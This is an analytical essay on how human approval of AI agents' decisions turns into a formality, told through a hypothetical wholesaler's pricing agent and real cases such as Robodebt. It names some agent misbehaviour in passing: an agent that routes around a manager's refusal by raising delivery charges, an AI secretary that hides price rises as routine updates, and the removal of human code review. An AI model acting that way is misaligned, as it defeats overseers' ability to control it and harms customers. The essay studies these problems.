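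Asking managers whether they feel in control could create the same illusion. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, therefore combines drivers' reports with measures of their behaviour. The wholesaler could similarly ask its managers to predict what the pricing agent would do if the owner forbade price rises, and then rerun the agent to check. A manager who hadn't expected it to withdraw the discounts would learn something about both the agent and his control over it.

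## When does human approval become a formality?

Many firms try to keep control of an AI agent by having a person approve its proposals. Suppose the wholesaler's owner does this after losing the small cafés. The sales manager must now approve every price change, and the pricing agent sends him about 400 proposed changes a day. He approves nearly all of them, and the firm's records show his name beside each one.

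A nominal participant is a person who keeps a role and its formal authority but no longer affects what the organization does. Four questions help to decide whether the sales manager has become one:

- Information: does he know enough about a proposal to recognize a bad one?
- Time: can he think about it before he has to answer?
- Power to refuse: can he say no without suffering for it?
- Effect: if he refused, would the outcome be different?

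He has to pass all four. If he can block any price but can't tell a good one from a bad one, he has no reason to block one rather than another. If the owner pays him a bonus on the margin and wants a written explanation of every refusal, he will probably refuse less often than he thinks he should. And a refusal achieves little if the agent responds by raising the delivery charge for the same cafés. The answers can also vary from case to case, so he may help decide the price of cooking oil, which he follows closely, while his approval of napkin prices is a formality.

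A high approval rate alone doesn't show that approval has become a formality, because a manager who studied every proposal and agreed with each one would pass all four tests.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior has formal authority and a subordinate recommends projects. Neither knows the projects' payoffs at first. The superior learns them with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder.

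If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because their interests partly overlap and a project she chose blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e, although he has no formal authority.

Suppose the sales manager needs eight minutes to check a price change properly and has 480 minutes a day. He can check 60 of the 400 proposals, so E is 60/400, or 0.15. If the pricing agent is informed in 90% of cases, its real authority is 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765, which means it settles 306 cases a day. If the number of proposals doubled and his hours stayed the same, the agent's share would rise to about 83%.

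In the model, a manager also has less reason to check an agent's work as the agent improves. Let B be what she gains from her own favourite project and αB what she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, so that α measures how closely their interests match. Let e be the probability that the subordinate is informed. Becoming informed herself is then worth (1 − αe)B to her. This is 0.58B with a pricing clerk for whom α is 0.7 and e is 0.6, but only 0.19B with an AI agent for which both are 0.9. It is reasonable to check a reliable agent less often, but the manager may then fail to notice if a software update makes it less reliable.

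The model omits several things that matter at the wholesaler. A superior in the model either understands a case completely or knows that she doesn't, whereas the sales manager could spend 72 seconds on each proposal and believe he had checked all 400. A subordinate in the model who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, which accounts for the remaining 34 cases. An AI agent may send a confident proposal anyway, and if the manager approves those too, 340 changes a day go through unchecked. An informed refusal always succeeds in the model, so the model can't represent a manager who fails the fourth test.

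The model includes the subordinate's motivation, but this part may not apply to an AI agent. Aghion and Tirole conclude that it is best to keep superiors somewhat overloaded, because people try harder when they expect to get their way, and a superior with too little time can't discourage her staff by constantly overruling them. But if the pricing agent prepares its proposals the same way however often the manager overrules it, overloading him reduces the firm's control without producing any extra initiative.

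### What reviewers do under pressure

Some of the best evidence about overloaded reviewers comes from software companies, where a colleague must normally approve any change to shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the total number of changes had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

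| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This would be expected if people can properly check only a fixed number of changes. But reviewers may also approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or because AI reviewers had already made the comments a colleague would once have made.

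Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that this measure could miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. It is also possible that many of the earlier human approvals hadn't prevented many problems.

AI reviewers don't seem to solve the problem of time. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who had adopted it reported no less difficulty keeping up. The paper also describes a company, StrongDM, that instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

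More time might not be enough either, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite good reason to doubt it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. This was an exercise, so radiologists may be more careful with real patients. But even the most experienced often followed a bad suggestion, although they could see the images and were free to disagree.

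Reviewers may also have an incentive not to check. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if nobody did. Suppose the wholesaler had two managers approving prices and paid each according to how many proposals they cleared. Each would do best by skipping the checks while the other kept the firm's prices reliable, and worst by being the only one to check. Both would therefore skip the checks, although they would be better off if both checked. Hila uses the term "delegation lock-in" for cases where people who would rather verify an AI system's work stop doing so because they can't compete with those who don't.

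This argument is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it depends on what the firm rewards. The owner could instead pay the managers for the errors they find. Hila expects rules and audits to help in this way, and thinks people will cooperate more easily in small groups.

Legislators often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make it easier to defend using a faulty algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The wholesaler could get some evidence by slipping twenty bad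 prices in among the 400 and counting how many the sales manager stops.

### An assistant that reads for the reviewer

If the sales manager can't read 400 proposals, the firm could give him an AI assistant to read them. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an assistant for a software organization made up of AI agents. The agents divide up the work, review one another's code and adopt rules for themselves.

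In the first version of this organization, a person joined as an ordinary member and had to work out from the agents' records what was stuck and who was dealing with it. The second version added an AI secretary that could help with the person's own work, but the person still had to make sense of most of the records. In the third, the person deals mainly with the secretary, which summarizes what the agents are doing, passes on decisions that need human judgement and shows the underlying evidence on request. It also turns the person's remarks into tasks, concerns or proposed rules.

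Four of the paper's authors, who hadn't helped design the system, tried the second and third versions and found the third easier to follow. This is weak evidence that other people would too. The four also ran into a problem that clearer summaries couldn't solve. The agents kept working while the person was thinking, and another agent with enough authority could settle a question before the person answered. The person could pause the organization, but pausing it for every important decision would leave the agents waiting much of the time.

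The secretary gives the person more usable information and saves time, so it helps with the first two tests. But the person depends on the secretary to decide what needs human attention. If the wholesaler's secretary filed a long series of 1% price rises under routine updates, the sales manager could ask to see the evidence, but he would have no reason to. Du and colleagues acknowledge that heavy filtering can hide important disagreements. Senior people have always relied on staff to decide what reaches them, but they can usually hear from others too, such as a customer who calls to complain. The sales manager would need a source of information that doesn't pass through the secretary.

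The secretary can also change what an instruction does. If the person says the agents should always review a certain kind of change, the secretary may turn this into a proposed rule that still needs the organization's usual approval. The person may think the matter is settled when the agents have received only a suggestion.

### Who is to blame for an approval nobody considered?

Storrs-Fox argues that a mixed group of people and AI agents is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act, which he thinks requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the act about. He thinks it matters a great deal whether we can blame the group. In Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave patients contaminated blood products, each person's share of the blame may be very small, and only the state as a whole may be fully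 culpable. If a mixed group did something as bad without people in the right roles, there might be nobody to bear most of the blame.

Storrs-Fox leaves open which roles are appropriate. The sales manager must approve any price change, but a glance at the screen hardly seems to apply anyone's moral understanding to whether a café can afford the increase. Giving him too much to read does not clear the firm of all blame, though, because the condition concerns what the firm was able to do. The owner chose the arrangement, and she could have hired a second reviewer or told the agent to propose fewer changes. So the firm is at least culpable for an arrangement that let unfair prices go out unread, even if it is less clear that it is culpable for each price.

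The sales manager may get more blame than he deserves. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in his position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the attention afterward fell on the pilots, although automation had shaped the situation they suddenly had to deal with.

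The sales manager would be easy to blame, since the firm's records show his name on every price. He does bear some of the blame if he never told the owner that he could check only 60 a day. But if she knew that and kept asking for 400 approvals, she bears much more of the responsibility for what he missed.

### Directing without approving every case

People can direct an organization without examining each of its decisions. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Zach Maybury, technology chief of the betting company DraftKings, as saying it would never have enough people to put into all its loops of AI agents. If he is right, requiring approval for everything would only lead people to approve more decisions without reading them.

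Suppose the sales manager stops approving prices one by one. Instead, he sets a rule that no small café's bill may rise by more than 3% in a quarter without his consent, and each day he checks 60 price changes chosen at random. If 20 of the day's 400 changes share a fault, he can expect to find three of them, and the chance that he misses all 20 is less than 4%. The other 17 will take effect, but once he has seen the problem he can change the rule for every price the agent sets from then on. Under the old arrangement, he might have found the same three faults and refused only those three prices.

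Sampling is much worse at catching rare mistakes. If only one of the 400 changes is bad, there is an 85% chance that he won't see it. That risk may be acceptable for a price the firm can correct the next day, but not for a decision that could ruin a customer or that nobody can reverse. The firm should still require his approval before the agent makes such decisions, and they should be few enough for him to consider each one.

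Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without asking first, and the superior can overrule him later at some cost. If reversing a price change costs the wholesaler £50 in refunds and apologies, the manager would leave a £20 mistake alone and reverse a £500 one. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from intervening only in important matters. A superior who rubber-stamps a proposal doesn't know enough to do anything else, whereas one who intervenes only in important matters could overrule a minor decision but chooses not to.

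According to Oreskovic, the security chief of the job site Indeed suggests constantly testing whether processes that use AI produce the desired results. Diya Jolly, the product and technology chief of the accounting software firm Xero, would give agents a lot of freedom on tasks with a clear right answer, but finds it hard to remove people from decisions that need judgement. Those decisions probably also take people longest to check, so they may soon fill a reviewer's day. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

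The four tests still apply to a manager who works this way, but now to the policy. He needs to see cases the agent hasn't selected for him, and to have time to think about what they have in common. He must also be free to change the rule, and the agent's prices have to change when he does. A manager who passes these tests directs the firm's pricing even though he never sees most of the prices. The firm should then stop recording his approval of the 340 changes a day that he hasn't read.

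## Can an organization act with nobody directing it?

A sales manager who sets the pricing rules and checks a sample of prices still directs the wholesaler's pricing. Suppose he retires and the owner doesn't replace him. The pricing agent keeps applying his old rules and decides for itself how to price anything they don't cover, but nobody checks a sample any more. The firm keeps trading, and its customers may not notice the change for months.

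Long before AI, people worried about ministries and large companies in which humans held every post and yet nobody seemed to be in charge. Max Weber, Hannah Arendt and Niklas Luhmann each explained how that could happen. To compare their explanations, suppose that before the wholesaler had any AI agents, one of its buyers had dropped the local flour mill for an importer who charged 4% less.

### Offices and rules

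Weber, a German sociologist, described bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*. Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that his account was an ideal type, a simplified model to compare with real organizations. In the model, trained officials hold posts in a hierarchy, keep written files and decide cases by general rules. Unlike vassals, who were loyal to a lord, they are loyal to the purpose of their office. Weber thought a bureaucracy worked better the more thoroughly it kept love and hatred out of its business. He had companies in mind as well as ministries, because capitalist firms needed decisions they could calculate in advance.

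Suppose the wholesaler requires its buyers to change supplier whenever an approved rival offers the same grade for at least 3% less. The buyer files both quotes, checks her spending limit and signs the order. She likes the miller and is sorry to switch, but any competent buyer would have done the same. Weber would still see direction here, because somebody wrote the rule, and he held that the head of a bureaucracy, such as a minister or an owner, is never purely a bureaucrat. But he also thought the head is often an amateur dealing with expert officials.

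An AI agent has no friends at the mill to favor, but replacing Weber's clerk with one may still make the firm less bureaucratic in his sense. One could read the clerk's rule and work out what she would do. A simple program that applied the 3% rule would fit Weber's model better than any clerk. But the wholesaler's agent has a goal, to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost, and no rule that settles which supplier to use. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* reports that Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, calls AI agents "nondeterministic" and warns that they can do things people don't expect. He therefore wants agencies to test them constantly.

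### Rule by nobody

Arendt, a political philosopher, thought that a bureaucracy could be a tyranny. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she wrote that rule by nobody is still a kind of rule, and in some circumstances one of the cruellest. In *On Violence* (1969), she added bureaucracy to the forms of government that the Greeks had named, such as monarchy (rule by one) and oligarchy (rule by a few). She described it as rule by an intricate system of bureaus in which nobody can be held responsible.

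Arendt starts from the traditional idea that a tyranny is a government that doesn't have to account for itself. She concludes that rule by nobody is the most tyrannical of all, because people don't even know whom to ask for an account, whereas a tyrant's subjects do, even if he refuses to answer. In an extract published by The New York Review of Books, she adds that people in a fully developed bureaucracy have nobody to argue with, present grievances to or put under pressure. She calls this "a tyranny without a tyrant", in which everyone is equally powerless.

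According to the Hannah Arendt Center (2022), Arendt's earlier book *The Origins of Totalitarianism* described a different kind of bureaucracy, in which colonial officials in India, Egypt and Algeria ruled through personal power outside the law. She only later worried that administrators would replace self-government in democratic republics.

Suppose the miller calls to complain. The buyer says she had to follow the 3% rule. The operations manager says he introduced the rule to stay within the budget, and the finance manager says the bank insisted on the budget. They are all telling the truth, and the miller can't change anybody's mind about the mill because nobody has considered it. This is Arendt's complaint on a very small scale. But the miller can sell his flour to someone else, whereas a citizen can't choose a different tax office, so the word "tyranny" fits a public agency much better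 than a wholesaler.

If an AI agent had dropped the mill, the miller might find it easier to argue against the decision. The agent could answer him immediately and at length, and he might even persuade it, as customers persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes. But unless his complaint reached one of the managers, he still wouldn't have a person to hold accountable.

### An organization made of decisions

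Luhmann, also a German sociologist, didn't think an organization needed somebody behind its decisions. Grothe-Hammer (2022), in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, explains that for Luhmann an organization consists of decisions, and that a decision is a communication rather than an event in somebody's head. "We are hiring Anna" is a decision if it also conveys that the firm could have hired someone else. Andersen, in *The undecidability of decision*, says this definition is meant to avoid reducing decisions to the intentions of an agent.

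A decision is open to rejection because everyone can see that there was an alternative. Organizations deal with this by using decisions as premises for further decisions. These premises include rules, goals, reporting lines and who holds which post. If the buyer ignores the 3% rule, her colleagues can treat that as a decision too, and they then have to decide how to respond.

Luhmann treats people as part of the organization's surroundings rather than as parts of the organization. It still needs them, because communication happens only when one person expresses something and another understands that they have. But their thoughts are not part of the organization. The buyer's regret about the miller stays outside the wholesaler unless she says something that others take up.

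As decisions build on one another, people lose sight of the uncertainty behind them, because each person draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958), and Luhmann gives it a chapter in *Organization and Decision*. At the wholesaler, suppose the finance manager expects flour prices to rise by between 2% and 9%, and puts 5% in the budget. The operations manager introduces the 3% rule to stay within that budget, and the buyer drops the mill. She doesn't know that the rise might be only 2%, in which case the firm could have afforded to keep the mill.

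On this theory, the owner directs the firm only as far as later decisions use hers as a premise. If she tells the buyers to favour local producers but everyone keeps applying the 3% rule, she has made a decision without directing anything.

An AI agent seems to change little here. Luhmann wrote that even a machine's operation can count as a decision once somebody makes an issue of it, so the agent's order counts once the miller complains, if not before. But suppose that at night, while everyone is asleep, the agent sends its order for ten tonnes of flour to an AI agent at the importer, and the wholesaler's pricing agent then adjusts the price of flour. On Grothe-Hammer's account, communication requires at least two human beings, so strictly speaking the wholesaler has made no decision, even though it has bought the flour.

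It would be more natural to allow AI agents to take part. The theory needs people because their behavior is neither random nor fully determined, so their interactions can produce something new. AI agents arguably meet that requirement too.

Luhmann explains well how an organization can carry on without a director, but his account is little help to the miller, who wants to know who owes him an explanation.

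### Where the responsibility goes

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that we should judge each official by what they contributed and what excuses they had, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole.

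Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or procedure and blocks feedback from the people it affects. For example, airline staff at the gate may have to turn a passenger away under a policy they didn't write and can't waive. The passenger can complain to them, but the complaint never reaches anyone who could change the policy. The airline avoids blame, but it also doesn't learn that the policy is bad.

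Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) studied what happened to officials' discretion as computers took over their cases at Dutch agencies that dealt with student grants and traffic fines. They distinguish three kinds of bureaucracy. In a street-level bureaucracy, caseworkers meet applicants and use their own judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, a computer guides the caseworker through each case. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases without a caseworker, and the discretion passes to the people who design the system. For example, whoever turns the rules on student grants into software has to decide exactly what counts as living away from home, and that choice determines the outcome of thousands of cases.

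An AI agent can shift discretion again, this time to the agent itself. A designer who writes a rule into software has chosen that rule. But when the owner gave the pricing agent a margin target, neither she nor the company that sold her the software chose what small cafés would pay. A responsibility gap could arise this way.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia began using a computer system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. According to the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services had devised the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward in 2015.

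The scheme relied on averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the department used tax records that could cover a whole year, and it spread the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed a benefit for the other half. Averaging showed an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while she was claiming. The department could demand money back unless she could prove otherwise.

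By Christmas 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. A court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and it ended the next year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, put the number of victims at over 500,000 and quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had promised the inquiry while in opposition, so it had a political interest in the verdict, but the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was a former chief justice of Queensland.

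Robodebt applied a rule without regard for persons, as Weber's officials would have done, but his officials were supposed to apply the law, and this rule broke it. Luhmann's theory fits more closely. The scheme averaged a person's annual income over fortnights, treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight, and calculated a debt from it. Each step left out the doubt about when the person had earned the money. The people who chose averaging held the important discretion, as Bovens and Zouridis would have expected.

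Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would restore the kind of link that Davies describes. Managers would have to consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback, and senior officials would spend time in front-line jobs. People affected by an automated decision would have a clear way to seek a review, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms.

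iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle. But an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that little has changed. It describes government assessments in which a reviewer who disagrees with the outcome can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again. If that is accurate, the accountability sink includes the appeal process.

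### Public agencies and AI agents

Robodebt wasn't technically an AI system, a lawyer points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Agencies are now trying AI agents, but most of the evidence is plans and pilots. The US health department's 2025 inventory listed several "agentic" tools, but more than half of all the AI uses in it were pilots or had not yet started (FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*).

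*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said his department no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop. He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. This is a proposal, not a description of a working system. Monitoring might reveal that an agent had entered a network it shouldn't have, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that the agent had refused a grant to a farmer who was entitled to one.

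Kansas's labour department has automated the adjudication of some cases, and its staff concentrate on those that need human judgement, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The article doesn't make clear whether an AI agent or a fixed set of rules decides the automated cases. Either way, a person or a system has to determine which cases need human judgement.

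Britain's Department for Work and Pensions keeps people in charge of individual decisions but is testing a machine learning model that picks benefit claims for them to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of the model's criteria are confidential, which makes it hard for claimants to challenge being selected. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say only 21% of reviews find a payment error. So for most claimants who are reviewed, being selected matters more than the final decision.

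An official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs likewise told Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. But FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* also reports a complaint that the department has cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. In a separate pension service, the department's inspector general found problems with 8,000 automated decisions or letters, some of which omitted findings in the claimant's favour.

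### Who is "nobody"?

The main objection to saying that nobody directs an organization is that it helps the people responsible, such as a system's designers or an agency's minister, avoid blame. Robodebt supports the objection, because the inquiry into it singled out particular people. Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion", according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023), and a sealed chapter of her report recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, though a referral is not a conviction. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) reports that parts of the report went to bodies including the federal police and the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

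Identifying these officials took a Royal Commission that heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Even then, it had so little direct evidence that it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefs. A person who has just received a debt notice can't investigate like this, so to her it is as if nobody were directing the organization, even though an inquiry can name the officials years later.

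Arendt could accept much of the objection. Elbe's *Herrschaft des Niemand* connects rule by nobody with Arendt's portrait of the officials who carried out Nazi mass murder, and describes it as a diagnosis of depersonalization. Yet in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt insisted that a court must treat a defendant as a person who did certain things, even if he calls himself a cog. Her point about tyranny concerns what it is like to live under a bureaucracy, and a trial long afterwards doesn't change that.

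In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that if we think of states and corporations simply as extensions of ourselves, we risk "letting them off the hook" for the choices they make on our behalf. He compares them to AI systems because people built all of them for their own convenience and gave them superhuman powers but no conscience. He also considers it robot-like that modern states and corporations work with very different people and in very different places.

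Runciman accepts that the comparison has limits. States and corporations are not purely mechanical, because so far they have always been made up partly of people, though he thinks AI may change that. Blaming the organization doesn't excuse its people. The Australian state can owe Robodebt's victims compensation while particular officials answer for what they did.

So people did direct Robodebt. They chose the averaging and the computer carried out their choice, even though nobody considered most of the debts individually. The wholesaler's lost cafés are a harder case, because nobody decided to get rid of them. An inquiry with every document and witness could establish who set the margin target, who installed the pricing agent and who failed to check its prices, but not who made that decision.

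## Is it the same organization once its people are replaced?

Firms routinely outlast everyone who works for them. When one of the wholesaler's buyers retired and someone new took over her job, no customer thought the firm had ended. If the firm could replace all twelve of its people with other people over thirty years and remain the same firm, it isn't obvious why replacing them with AI agents over three years should be different.

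The question is about identity, not resemblance. A woman of sixty may have little in common with the girl she was at ten, but she is the same person. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, asks whether, after a change, the same group still exists in altered form or a new group has replaced it.

### Starbucks without people

Brouwer and colleagues extend their Starbucks example beyond the planning software that takes over a belief about Namibia. They imagine that the company keeps replacing parts of itself with programs, robotic arms, self-driving vehicles and hard drives until it has no human parts, and that no replacement changes its overall behaviour. Since Starbucks still behaves as it always did, they see no reason to stop ascribing to it the beliefs and aims we ascribed to it before.

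For anyone who accepts their functionalism, this is a good argument that an agent remains, but it doesn't establish that the same agent remains. An exact copy of the company in another country would behave the same way and would also be an agent, but it wouldn't owe the rent on the original's cafés. A firm can also change its behavior and remain the same firm, as when a new human buyer haggles harder than the last one.

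Brouwer and colleagues separately ask whether the remaining agent is collective, since replacing its people might have turned Starbucks into one complicated robot. By their criterion, it is collective only if some of its interacting parts are agents whose agency helps explain what the whole does.

Some ways of replacing the wholesaler's staff meet this condition. If twelve AI agents each take over a post, with their own targets, and settle stock and prices among themselves, anyone predicting the firm's next move has to consider what the purchasing agents are trying to achieve and how the pricing agents will respond. The firm is then a collective agent with no people in it. A single agent could do the work of all three buyers, as long as it still had other agents to deal with. But if one AI agent does everything, the firm is not a collective agent, just as a window cleaner who works alone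 is not.

Keeping people on the staff doesn't guarantee a collective agent either. In a firm staffed by twelve people, one AI agent might draft every order, price and refund, and the staff might send them out unread. These people are agents, but as long as they never refuse or change anything, their agency explains nothing about what the firm does except that the drafts go out. By Brouwer and colleagues' criterion, the firm would not be a collective agent.

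Programs that follow fixed rules, such as one that reorders flour whenever stock falls below 40 sacks, are harder to classify. Brouwer and colleagues favour an undemanding idea of agency, and they accept that a sufficiently undemanding one might include even a motion sensor. But even if the flour program is an agent, saying that it wants full shelves explains nothing that its rule doesn't already explain. A firm that ran entirely on such rules would probably not be collective.

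### One thing with different parts at different times

In *The Identity of Social Groups*, Fine (2020) treats a group much like a material object to explain how it can change its members. His theory uses two ways of combining parts into a whole.

A rigid embodiment consists of particular things in a particular relation. In *Organisations and Variable Embodiments*, Ferrario, Masolo and Porello repeat Fine's example of a ham sandwich, which is two slices of bread and a slice of ham, with the ham between the bread. Fine writes such a whole as a, b, c/R, where a, b and c are the parts and R is the relation. A different slice or a different arrangement would make a different rigid embodiment. Two distinct committees can therefore have exactly the same members, because the same people stand in different relations in each.

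A variable embodiment has different parts at different times. An example is the water in a river, meaning whatever water is there at the time. A principle, F, picks out a rigid embodiment for each moment, and Fine writes the lasting thing as /F/. For the wholesaler, F might pick out twelve people at one time, in the relations set out in the firm's chart, and four people and three AI agents at a later date, in somewhat different relations. These would be two stages of one firm.

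Fine doesn't require the relations to stay the same. He imagines a society called the Inconstants, whose policy is to change its structure radically every year. If it kept the same structure for two years running, it would break the policy that makes it the society it is.

The theory allows an organization to survive the replacement of all its people, but it doesn't settle whether the wholesaler would. One principle picks out the firm at every stage, including the stage at which it has no people, while another picks out the same things until the last person leaves and nothing afterwards. Both are good principles, so we need a reason to think that one of them is the wholesaler's. Ferrario and colleagues complain that Fine has left the principle, F, a "black box".

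### Four criteria

One answer is continuity of structure. On this criterion, the wholesaler lasts as long as it has the same posts, related in the same way, whoever holds them. This fits ordinary staff turnover well. But Greenwood (2019), in *On the Persistence of Social Groups*, doubts that groups survive changes of membership by keeping their structure or function, and some groups do seem to depend on particular people. Lasagni's example is the band Florence and the Machine, which has changed its musicians but would probably not be the same band without its singer, Florence Welch. Lasagni answers that a structure can require a particular person in a particular post.

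A structure can also restrict what kind of thing may hold a post, which could exclude AI agents but not new human staff. Lasagni remarks in a note that only individuals or other groups hold the posts in organized groups. If "individuals" means human beings, an AI agent that does a buyer's work leaves the buyer's post vacant. One vacancy needn't end the organization, since Fine allows a place in a structure to stand empty, as when a family has one parent, but twelve would be a more serious problem. However, the wholesaler defined its posts by their tasks and powers, and unless its rules reserve them for people, there seems to be no reason to count them as vacant.

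Continuity of members is a more obvious criterion for those who think a group is its members. According to Pagano (2023), only a minority of philosophers think this, while most think a group is a single thing. In its strictest form, the criterion implies that the wholesaler ended the first time a clerk resigned, which nobody in business believes. Under a looser version, a firm survives a change if at least half of its members stay, so it could gradually replace everybody.

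Having the same aims is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same organization. Lasagni mentions fashion houses that switched some of their factories to making surgical gowns and masks during the pandemic, and they surely didn't become new companies. A rival wholesaler may have exactly the same aims as this one and still be a different firm. Brouwer and colleagues have a better version, which looks at how an organization's beliefs, aims and actions fit together over time. They compare it to the idea that a person survives through psychological continuity. If the wholesaler's people plan a second depot and borrow money for it, and the AI agents that succeed them sign the lease and pay back the loan, it makes much more sense to see one firm carrying out its plan than a second firm finishing what the first began.

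Legal identity is the easiest to check, because the wholesaler is the same company as long as it has the same entry on the register. But many groups, such as bands and reading circles, have no legal identity at all. A company can also keep its legal identity after losing everything else that matters. If the owner sold the stock, premises and customer list to another company, and all the staff moved there, the original company might have only a name and a bank account left.

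### Emptying the twelve posts

Suppose AI agents take over the wholesaler's posts one at a time, first those of the buyers, pricing clerks and complaints staff, then those of the managers, and finally the owner's job of running the firm. She puts her shares in a trust that does not interfere with the agents. Whether the law would allow this is a separate question. Later, a single model takes over all twelve posts at once. The table uses the looser criterion for who counts as a member.

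| Stage | Structure | Members | Aims | Legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person replaces one buyer | Same firm | Same firm | Same firm | Same firm |
| An AI agent replaces that buyer | Same, unless the post is for people only | Same | Same | Same |
| AI agents hold eight posts | Same, unless those posts are for people only | Same | Same, if the agents keep the firm's aims | Same |
| AI agents hold eleven posts | Same, on that condition | Same | Same, if they keep its aims | Same |
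| AI agents hold all twelve posts | Same, on that condition | Same if AI agents are members, otherwise the firm has ended | Same, if they keep its aims | Same |
| One model takes over every post overnight, as twelve separate agents | Same, on that condition | The old firm has ended | Same, if they keep its aims | Same |
| The model merges the posts and works as one agent | Probably a different firm | The old firm has ended | Same, if it keeps the firm's aims | Same |

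The firm could lose most of its people before the criteria gave different results. The difference in results at the twelfth post depends entirely on whether AI agents can be members.

Changing the model overnight affects whether the organization is still the same one only if its identity depends on its members. When Andon Labs changed the model behind Mona, the café in effect got a new manager, and the wholesaler would likewise get twelve new staff. But a human firm that dismissed everybody on Friday and hired twelve new people on Monday would still have to pay Thursday's invoices, which suggests that the membership criterion is too strict even in its looser version.

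An organization's structure survives replacement more easily. One holder can fill two posts, as Ferrario and colleagues show with an association in which John is both a member and the president. Twelve copies of a model could therefore keep the wholesaler's structure, as long as each had its own records and powers. But suppose the finance manager has to approve any order above £10,000 independently of the buyer. An agent that does both jobs can't independently approve its own order. Merging the posts removes that relation and most of the others on the chart.

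Structure can't be the whole answer, because more than one firm can have the same structure. If the twelve former staff opened a wholesaler across the road and took up their old posts, both firms would have the old structure, but they couldn't both be the old firm. The new business would have the better claim if identity depended on members. But a flour mill that the old firm owed money would rightly send its bill to the old address.

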